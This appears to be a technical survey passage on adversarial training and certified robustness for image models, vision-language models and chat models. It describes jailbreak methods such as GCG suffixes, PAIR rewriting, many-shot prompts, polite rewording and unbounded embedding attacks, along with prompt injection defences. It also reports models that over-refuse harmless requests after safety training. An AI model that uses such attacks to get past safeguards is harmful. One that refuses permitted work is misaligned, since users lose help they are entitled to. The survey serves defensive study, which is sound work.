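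Another approach avoids adversarial training of the large pre-trained network by leaving it unchanged. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) trains a robust auto-encoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and passes each image through it first. Because add-ons have often lost their apparent gains, such a combination needs to be tested with an attack designed for both parts together.

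### Robust pre-training can improve clean accuracy

Adversarial pre-training can also be useful when attacks aren't a concern. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 other classification tasks. With the features frozen, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12. They reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for ordinary networks, but on several tasks the difference was less than one percentage point.

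When the researchers retrained all the layers, the gains shrank. Starting from robust rather than ordinary weights raised accuracy from 97.7% to 98.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.2% to 89.2% on CIFAR-100. On flowers and pets, the ordinary networks did very slightly better. Robust starting weights also improved object detection and instance segmentation.

This is surprising because the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, and more accurate networks usually transfer better. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer separately. Among networks trained with the same ℓ2 budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better.

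The best training budget was 3 for transfer to CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most of the other tasks. Enlarging the small CIFAR images to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over many new ones, which makes the differences between classes larger in ℓ2. When the researchers shrank the other datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best budgets became similar to those for CIFAR. Without this shrinking, large budgets presumably work less well because they train the network to ignore small differences that the new task depends on.

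The clean gains extend to text but are small. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that adversarial pre-training improved the language model RoBERTa-large on six of eight standard language tests, by at most 0.7 points. None of these clean results shows that robustness transfers. After ordinary retraining of every layer, a network can have better clean accuracy because of its robust start and still fail under attack, as the network with the negligible feature penalty did.

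### Robustness from examples in a prompt

A transformer can also adapt to a task without changing its weights, by using labelled examples in its prompt (in-context learning). *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that, under strong assumptions, a transformer can keep all of its robustness when it adapts this way.

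In the pre-training, each task has two classes of points. An example with label y, which is 1 or −1, is

x = y · U · a,

where a is a Gaussian vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, and U is a random rotation (or reflection) that differs between tasks. The transformer receives N clean labelled examples and one unlabelled point, which the attacker may move by an ℓ2 distance of at most b. Adversarial pre-training minimises the loss on these attacked points across many tasks.

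Ignoring the rotation, the best classifier without an attack uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ. Under attack, the best weights are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ · ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = b.

Suppose one coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both are equally informative, and the ordinary weights of 1 and 10 put them on the same scale. But an attacker with a budget of 0.35 can shift the second coordinate by more than three times its mean. For this budget, τ is about 0.5 and the robust weights are about 0.67 and 0.20, so the robust classifier relies much less on the second coordinate.

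Kumano proves that a single transformer can approximate the robust rule for every rotation, including rotations absent from pre-training. Its error under attack exceeds the lowest possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The number of layers must be at least the number of distinct variances that matter to the task, which is two in this example. Ordinary pre-training cannot in general reach the same robustness, even with unlimited tasks and examples. (If all the variances are equal, the two rules coincide.)

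An earlier analysis by Kumano and colleagues covered only one layer and a narrower kind of data. It bounded the expected margin under attack, which does not directly bound robust accuracy. The new result removes those restrictions but still assumes linear attention, which omits the exponential weighting of real transformers. It also assumes that all tasks share the same μ and Σ, and that the attack budget is smaller than the length of μ. The theorem does not cover a new task that differs by more than a rotation, or an attacker that uses another norm. Kumano and colleagues also prove that the robust model can lose clean accuracy even with unlimited data, and that it needs more examples in the prompt than an ordinary model.

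### Object detection

An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. An attacker may therefore try to make objects disappear, add false ones, change labels or move boxes. Adversarial training usually covers only one or two of these goals.

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) built a Lipschitz-constrained version of SSD, a widely used convolutional detector. They replaced most of its layers with near-orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort. They constrained the part that assigns classes but not the part that places the boxes. A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies each convolution's output by a scaling factor, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant.

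The table compares detectors on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, at an ℓ2 budget of 5. Spread evenly over a 300-by-300 colour image, this budget changes each value by about 2.5 brightness steps. The score is mean average precision (higher is better), and a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Adversarial training used a budget of 1 and only the first two attacks, which raise the classification loss and the box-placement loss.

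| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | Adversarially trained SSD | Adversarially trained SLipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification loss | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Box-placement loss | 1.7 | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Invented objects | 0.7 | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing objects | 0.9 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Changed labels | 0.5 | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

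DAG, an older attack, tries to make the detector misclassify many candidate boxes at once. Adversarial training also worked well against the four attacks not used in training. The constraint alone was much weaker than adversarial training against all six attacks, though its score on clean images was nearly the same. Combining the two methods lowered the score on the two attacks used in training but raised it on the other four. The headline gain of 15 points was measured on the label-changing attack. The average gain over the four unseen attacks is 6.4 points, and the combination loses 2.9 points on clean images.

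The constraint worked better on simpler tasks. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the more strictly constrained detector, LipSSD, scored 76.8 on clean images, compared with 79.8 for SSD. Under the box-placement attack, raising the budget from 1 to 3 lowered LipSSD's score from 70.4 to 48.9 and SSD's from 27.5 to 7.0. On images of airport runways, LipSSD lost almost no clean accuracy, but it scored only 22.4 under the classification attack at a budget of 1.

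All six attacks use gradients, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful check for gradient masking. The constrained detectors took about twice as long to train. They have no certificates, because a certificate would have to cover the box positions and the later step that removes overlapping boxes. Lébé and colleagues describe a version of randomised smoothing that certifies both boxes and classes, but it needs about 2,000 runs of the detector per image.

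### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. It usually combines a language model with an image encoder such as CLIP, which turns the image into a list of numbers that the language model can use. A developer can make the encoder robust without retraining the language model. TeCoA, an early method, trains the encoder to match attacked images to text descriptions of their classes. FARE needs no labels. It trains the encoder to keep its output for each attacked image close to the original encoder's output for the clean image, so the language model still receives encodings similar to those it was trained on.

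McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, compared three versions of the LLaVA model. The first had no adversarial training. The second used a FARE encoder trained at 2/255. The third, Delta2, used adversarial training at 8/255 for both its encoder and its later instruction tuning. Their average scores under attack on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

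The researchers then tested whether extra computation when the model is used adds robustness. In one test, they instructed the model to rely on a short text description over the image if the two conflicted, and repeated the description up to five times in the prompt. They used PGD to change a photograph of a football to make the model answer "Cube", and similar attacks targeted the colour, texture and shape of objects in other images. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded.

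| Model | Budget 16/255, no description | Budget 16/255, repeated 5 times | Budget 64/255, no description | Budget 64/255, repeated 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| With FARE | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | No success in 100 steps | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Extra text helped the robust models more. The FARE model also lost most of its advantage at 64/255, which is 32 times its training budget. But the number of steps measures how quickly one attack succeeds, not robust accuracy, and an attacker with more time can take more steps.

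A second test used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool commercial models. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on these images from 38.0% to 44.5% for plain LLaVA, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the FARE model and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the robust models' gains were statistically significant at the 1% level, but plain LLaVA's gain was only three points (six images) smaller than the FARE model's, and the significance test did not compare the gains with each other. More direct evidence comes from InternVL 3.5, a larger model trained to reason at length. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens per image made it significantly more robust only after the researchers had adversarially fine-tuned its encoder.

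### Several norms and unforeseen attacks

Adversarial training against attacks bounded in one norm can leave a model vulnerable to attacks bounded in another. We can see why in a linear classifier, where an ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ1 attacker, whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, puts the whole change into one input feature and lowers the margin by the budget times the largest absolute weight.

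Two linear classifiers with 100 inputs can both have a margin of 1 but resist different attacks. If the first has a single nonzero weight of 1 and the second has 100 weights of 0.1, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.15 lowers the first margin by 0.15 and the second by 1.5, so only the first classifier remains correct. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 lowers the first margin by 2 and the second by 0.2, so only the second remains correct. Training against the ℓ∞ attack therefore favours concentrated weights, while ℓ1 training favours spreading them out. Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that such a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model.

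The direct remedy is to run one attack per norm on each training image and train on the worst result, or on all of them. With three norms, this roughly triples the computation needed for attacks. Testing also becomes stricter, because the model must classify an image correctly under every attack, as with AutoAttack. If it classifies 50% of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attack and 60% under the ℓ2 attack, the share it classifies correctly under both can be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

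Many possible changes to an input don't fit any norm well. Kaufmann and colleagues built a benchmark of unforeseen attacks in which the attacker optimises the settings of effects such as simulated snow or fog. These effects can change the pixels by far more in total than the usual budgets allow. Minimising the loss within a small ℓ∞ box gives no guarantee against such attacks, so robustness to them has to be measured separately.

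### Shifts without an attacker

Images can also differ from the training data in ways that no attacker chose. Li and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on one kind of image from DomainNet, a dataset that includes photographs and sketches of the same types of object, and tested them on the other kinds. Accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds stayed fairly stable and closely followed accuracy on the familiar kind. Robustness to attack had instead risen and then fallen, so testing a model on unfamiliar kinds of image is a poor substitute for testing it under attack.

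Adversarial training can still help with some distribution shifts. Salman and colleagues found that robust ImageNet networks did better than ordinary ones on Stylized ImageNet, in which each object keeps its shape but has the texture of a painting. This result covers one kind of shift, and the training objective does not imply a benefit on others.

### What a Lipschitz bound carries over

A Lipschitz certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, no matter how an attacker finds it, so it also holds against new attacks that stay within that radius.

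The bound can also carry over to a new task. If a developer freezes a 1-Lipschitz feature extractor and adds a new last layer with spectral norm 1, the new network is also 1-Lipschitz, so its certificates are valid whatever the new classes are. However, the certified radii will be small if the old features don't separate the new classes by a large margin.

The certificate guarantees nothing for changes larger than its radius, and many ordinary changes are larger. Changing one pixel by 20 brightness steps in each colour has an ℓ2 length of about 35/255, just inside the usual radius of 36/255. Lowering the red value of every pixel in a 32-by-32 image by 10 steps has a length of about 1.25, nearly nine times that radius. If the left half of the image is black and the right half white, moving the boundary sideways by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other, a length of 9.8,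 or about 69 times the radius. The network may well classify the tinted and shifted images correctly, but this has to be tested.

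## Adversarial training of language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some users get round the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model comply. Adversarial training searches for such prompts during training and teaches the model to refuse them. The min-max objective is the same as for images, but the search, the set of allowed attacks and the loss have to change.

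### What changes when the input is text

An attack on an image can follow the gradient because pixel values can change by small amounts. In a prompt, the attacker can only swap, add or remove whole tokens, so such small changes are impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

No norm captures whether two prompts mean the same thing. "Tell me how to kill a Linux process" is an innocent request, but replacing the last two words can turn it into one for help with murder. A paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. A model whose answers changed little whenever few words changed would handle the Linux example badly, so it is not clear that a developer wants smoothness.

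*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training against image attacks from training against jailbreaks by what each achieves. Image attacks are bounded and preserve meaning, so training against them makes a network smoother. A jailbreak can be any text, and training against jailbreaks restricts what the model will output.

HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful behaviours with a standard way of testing attacks on them. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that get the model to exhibit the behaviour, usually as judged by another model. A low rate, like a high robust accuracy, may not hold against a better attack. A model can also achieve a low rate by refusing everything, so the rate means little without a measure of how useful the model still is.

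### Training on text attacks

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, was the first method to work well on language models. Jain and colleagues made an earlier attempt that trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, without updating the attacks as the model changed, and it failed.

R2D2 uses an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until a chosen harmful answer becomes likely. At each step, GCG uses gradients to propose several hundred token swaps, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the best. One attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on an A100 processor. Generating 8 new attacks for each of 500 weight updates would take more than 1,300 processor-hours.

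R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them gradually, much as "free" adversarial training reuses its perturbations. One update works as follows.

1. Draw 8 prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current weights.
3. Update the weights to lower the sum of three losses.

The first loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. The second is −log(q), where q is the probability of a fixed refusal. The third is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. The method restarts a fifth of the pool every 50 updates so that the attacks stay varied.

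The training run took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG's success rate against the trained model was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Averaged over three versions of GCG, the rate was about a quarter of that for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the model got 6.0, while a comparable chat model without adversarial training got 6.5.

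In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between model size and robustness within six families of models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger image networks tend to be more robust after adversarial training, but the HarmBench comparison used ordinary chat models, so the results don't conflict.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before its first layer. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Training on perturbed embeddings is called continuous adversarial training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) presents two versions of it, CAT and CAPO.

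For a harmful prompt x, the attacker may move every token's embedding by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. The budget is relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, and was between 5% and 10% of it for most of the models. Ten gradient steps look for the perturbation δ that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most likely. CAT then updates the weights to lower

−½ · log p(y | x + δ) + ½ · log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(answer | harmless prompt),

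where y is the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that". The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third preserves ordinary behaviour. Training uses seven harmless examples for each harmful one.

The second term has no lower limit. Lowering the harmful answer's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ makes no practical difference, but it reduces the logarithm by 11.5, as much as going from 1 to 10⁻⁵ does. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training, after which the model stopped answering harmless requests. They added cut-offs that make each of the first two terms almost flat once it is low enough. The R2D2 loss, −log(1 − p), flattens without a cut-off, but in their experiments it gave a much worse balance between robustness and usefulness.

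CAPO does without the harmless examples. It compares the model with its original version, using the quantity

h = log [ p(y | x + δ) / p(ŷ | x + δ) ] − log [ p₀(y | x) / p₀(ŷ | x) ],

where p₀ is the original model's probability, computed without an attack. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so the odds of refusing rather than giving the harmful answer should be e², or about 7.4, times as high under attack as they originally were without one. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting further than it needs to.

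Neither method would obviously help against real prompts. Two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart, 28 times a budget of 0.05. Real embeddings are not all perpendicular, but a ball that small around one token's embedding probably seldom contains another's. The perturbed inputs therefore correspond to no text that anyone could type, while GCG adds whole tokens, which puts its prompts outside the allowed set. Even solving the inner maximisation exactly would give no guarantee against jailbreaks.

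### The saving in computation

R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each attack, while CAT and CAPO need 10 of each. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO over a full run, assuming that R2D2 trains for 2,000 updates. HarmBench reports 500 updates, in which case the factor would be about 75 for CAPO and 177 for CAT.

The reported times also suggest that CAT needs much less compute than R2D2. CAT takes 3.2 seconds per update on one A100, so its 780 updates take about 42 minutes, compared with R2D2's 128 processor-hours. Some of the difference comes from CAT's fine-tuning method, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices (a technique called LoRA) and stores the rest of the model at low precision.

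### How well it carries over to text

The table gives results for three of the five models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The column on harmless requests gives the share of 40 such requests that the model answered. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The last three columns are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
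|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| + CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| + CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| + CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| + CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

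Robustness to perturbed embeddings carried over to text attacks, most reliably to GCG. Two of the CAT models remained vulnerable to PAIR. Performance fell more in conversation than on multiple-choice questions, with MT-Bench scores dropping by 0.75 points for Phi-3-Mini and 1.77 for Zephyr.

These gains depended on the attack used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but no perturbation, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points, or one prompt out of 40. CAPO with a single attack step cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, at least as much as the ten-step version, and showed no sign of the collapse that affects one-step training on images. They tested the one-step version only against GCG.

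They also ran an embedding attack with no limit on the perturbation, and it broke every model. This makes the evaluation more credible, because a failed attack would have suggested gradient masking. It also means that anyone with a model's weights can still get harmful answers from it by feeding in embeddings directly.

The claim of complete robustness for Phi-3-Mini with CAPO needs qualifying. With 40 prompts, a measured attack success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. An attack that fills the prompt with 64 examples of a compliant assistant succeeded on 17.5% of the requests to the CAPO version, but never on the CAT version.

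Xhonneux and colleagues suggest using the loss under a continuous attack as a substitute for GCG tests that takes less compute, because the two measures had a correlation of 0.99. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would have with only four data points, so the relationship may be much weaker across other models.

### Refusing too much

Zephyr trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote these requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones, and the model had apparently learned to react to the style. It refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when the request began with "Could you please".

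Standard MMLU tests miss this problem because they leave out the template that normally marks a chat model's prompt as a user's message, and models refuse much less without it. With the template, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, whereas the original Zephyr refused none. CAT had looked almost perfect on the 40 harmless requests, so one test of over-refusal isn't enough to rule it out.

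Rewording the harmful requests politely tests for the opposite mistake, which is answering a request the model should refuse. The success rate of these requests was 52.5% for the original Zephyr, 12.5% with R2D2 and 0% with CAT. For Gemma, CAPO raised the rate from 5% to 10%, a difference of two prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the automatic judge had missed some harmful answers, so the true rates may be higher.

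### Attacks on hidden layers and mixed attacks

Latent adversarial training perturbs the values at one or more of the network's hidden layers instead of the embeddings. Casper and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2024 with an untargeted attack, which raises the ordinary loss without aiming at a particular harmful answer. In some cases it helped remove models' responses to hidden triggers planted in their training data. Sheshadri and colleagues then added a targeted version and reported better robustness to jailbreaks than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computation. Each attack step can take less computation than in CAT, because if the perturbation enters halfway through the network, the search only has to rerun the upper half.

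MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines jailbreak text with embedding perturbations, so training also covers prompts that someone could send. They report a running time comparable to that of continuous methods.

Another refinement, WARDEN (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*), builds on CAT and CAPO by reweighting the training examples. It minimises the highest weighted average loss that any weights within a set distance of equal weights can produce, which puts more weight on the attacks that the model handles worst. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for instance, each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ) for some τ. With τ = 2, an example with a loss of 3 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 1.

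### A theory of continuous adversarial training

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) tries to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input. Fu and Wang analyse a linear transformer with one simplified attention layer in place of the language model. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear regression problem, and the model must predict the answer for one more point. An embedding matrix W first converts every input into an embedding.

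During training, the attacker moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last M inputs themselves, before W is applied, by up to ρ each. This imitates a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the squared error under the test attack is at most of order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + constant,

where σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of the trained W and σ_min is the smallest of them. For a given W, a larger training budget ε lowers the bound, even though the training attack and the test attack act in different places.

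The constant makes the theorem weaker than it looks. In the proof, it is the average squared answer, which is already larger than the error of a model that always predicts zero. The proof arrives at this constant by dropping the term that measures how well the predictions match the true answers. As ε grows, the trained model's predictions shrink towards zero and the bound falls towards the constant, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a robust model from one that ignores its prompt. The closest equivalent to a model that ignores its prompt would be a language model that refuses everything.

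The argument has other gaps. Training may produce a different W for each ε, and longer embeddings would make the same budget matter less. The proof also minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself. It covers regression with a linear transformer, under an attack that leaves the number of inputs unchanged, whereas a real suffix adds tokens. The result is a plausible account of one mechanism, but it doesn't show that this mechanism protects real language models.

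### ER-CAT

The bound does suggest a way to change W. Suppose that ε is 0.5 and that W has two singular values, 1.5 and 0.5. The fraction in the bound is then 5.125/0.125, or 41. If both singular values are 1, which has the same mean, the fraction is 2/1.0625, or 1.9. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss:

β · Σᵢ (σᵢ − mean)².

The penalty is 0.5β in the first case and zero in the second. The method is called embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training (ER-CAT). Shrinking both singular values to 0.1 would reduce the fraction in the bound further, to 0.003, but only by pushing the model towards predicting zero. The penalty doesn't reward this because it doesn't depend on the mean.

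They tested ER-CAT on six language models and six attacks. GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a second method called AutoDAN search for suffixes, DeepInception uses a role-play prompt written by people, and PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request. Each attack had five tries at each of 100 harmful requests, and the success rate is the average over all tries. Utility is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to an older OpenAI model's, corrected for length. Each cell gives the CAT figure, then the ER-CAT figure.

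| Model | Utility | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | AutoDAN | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.66 / 65.13 | 12.6 / 16.4 | 14.4 / 16.2 | 4.6 / 6.4 | 0.4 / 2.2 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 7.8 / 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.76 / 29.09 | 7.4 / 7.6 | 5.0 / 6.6 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 12.2 / 16.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 67.51 / 65.76 | 23.6 / 15.6 | 17.2 / 10.4 | 8.0 / 1.2 | 4.0 / 0.4 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 13.4 / 4.6 |
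| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.71 / 29.74 | 3.4 / 2.4 | 4.4 / 9.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.07 / 74.06 | 20.6 / 16.8 | 21.2 / 15.4 | 17.8 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 1.4 | 15.2 / 13.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.75 / 40.37 | 18.0 / 16.0 | 11.2 / 10.4 | 2.6 / 6.2 | 0.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 4.4 / 3.6 |

ER-CAT did best on Llama-2-7B, where every attack became less successful and utility fell by less than two points. On Vicuna-7B it kept far more of the model's utility but made every attack more successful, and PAIR's success rate doubled. On Llama-3.1-8B utility fell by 16 points, with little gain in robustness. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and utility, which is fair for Llama-2 and perhaps Qwen, but not for Llama-3.1.

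Both methods reduce utility a lot. The original Mistral-7B scored 90.96 and the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.99. The averages make the defences look somewhat stronger than they are, since an attacker can try again. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded at least once in five tries on 31% of requests with CAT and 34% with ER-CAT.

Computing the singular values added between 9% and 36% to the training time, with the largest percentage increase on the smallest model. The added time was between one and a half and three and a half minutes.

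### Whether the penalty explains the difference

Fu and Wang added a penalty in ER-CAT but also lowered the weight on the safety loss, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1. The lower weight alone would probably make a model more useful and easier to jailbreak, and Vicuna and, less clearly, Mistral changed in this way under ER-CAT. The paper does not report a run with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty, which would be needed to separate the effects of the two changes.

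Another test of the penalty's effect is to vary its strength, β, and the results show no clear trend. On Vicuna, utility was 59.0 at β = 0.2, 70.3 at 0.6 and 59.7 at 1.0, while GCG's success rate rose from 13.8% to 30.0% and then fell to 16.2%. With the weakest of these penalties, utility was already 22 points higher than with CAT, and making the penalty five times as strong added only 0.7 points. One would expect this if most of the improvement came from the lower safety weight.

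Fu and Wang's alternative explanation is that the AdamW optimiser cancels changes in β by rescaling gradients. But AdamW rescales the combined gradient, not each term separately, so the explanation works only if the penalty already dominates the gradient of the embedding matrix at β = 0.2.

CAT's results also depend a good deal on its settings. Fu and Wang relaxed its cut-offs, which raised Vicuna's utility from 23.6 to 36.7 but lowered Llama-3.1's from 52.5 to 45.7. A more careful search for settings might close part of the gap on Vicuna.

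The lower safety weight can't easily explain Llama-2's improved robustness against all six attacks. The penalty also changed W as intended, raising its smallest singular value and lowering its largest, though Fu and Wang say the spread may not have shrunk enough. So the penalty may well help some models, but the experiments don't show by how much.

ER-CAT's penalty acts on singular values but does not constrain the model's Lipschitz constant, so the method provides no certificate. The penalty evens out the singular values of the first matrix without limiting their mean, and it does not restrict how much later layers can amplify changes. Those layers include attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant.

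### Developers and prompt injection

According to Mazeika and colleagues, leading developers protect their models with red teaming (looking for failures before release), filters and trained refusals. Some of them now also use adversarial training, particularly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that the model reads while working for a user. The model should usually ignore the hidden instructions and finish the user's task rather than refuse it.

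Google wrote in May 2025 that it had fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios containing prompt injections from an automated attacker, to teach the model to ignore the injected instructions. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the browsing agent in its Atlas browser, and had then trained a new version of the agent on the attacks the attacker found. Both companies describe this training as one of several layers of defence, and OpenAI doubts anyone will ever solve prompt injection completely.

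Under stronger attacks designed for a particular defence, many published defences of language models have turned out to be much weaker than first reported.

### Certificates for language models

A certificate requires a precise set of attacks and a precise property that must hold under all of them. An open conversation has neither, because the attacker can write anything and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, usually made by another model that is sometimes wrong. Existing certificates therefore cover narrower problems, such as whether a classifier's label can change when an attacker replaces a few words with synonyms from a given list.

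A Lipschitz certificate on the embeddings would need a very large radius to cover changes to the text. If embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular, swapping a single token moves the input by 1.41, and swapping 20 tokens moves it by 6.3. The transformers with enforced weight norms lost almost half their accuracy at a Lipschitz bound of 10, so margins large enough to cover such distances seem unattainable for now.

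Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, provides a simpler kind of certificate against adversarial suffixes. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt before the model sees it, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is exactly the original request, so erase-and-check blocks the prompt whenever the filter flags that request on its own. If the filter flags 95 of 100 plain harmful requests, erase-and-check is guaranteed to block those 95 with any such suffix attached.

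The guarantee requires running the filter d + 1 times, and each extra run is another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check soon becomes impractical. The method guarantees nothing against PAIR or a polite rewording, because neither leaves the original request in the prompt.

SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, adapts randomised smoothing. It randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and follows the majority. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak stops working once a certain number of its characters change. This is plausible for GCG's suffixes, which are often gibberish, but much less so for a persuasive request in ordinary English, which people and language models can still understand despite a few typos.
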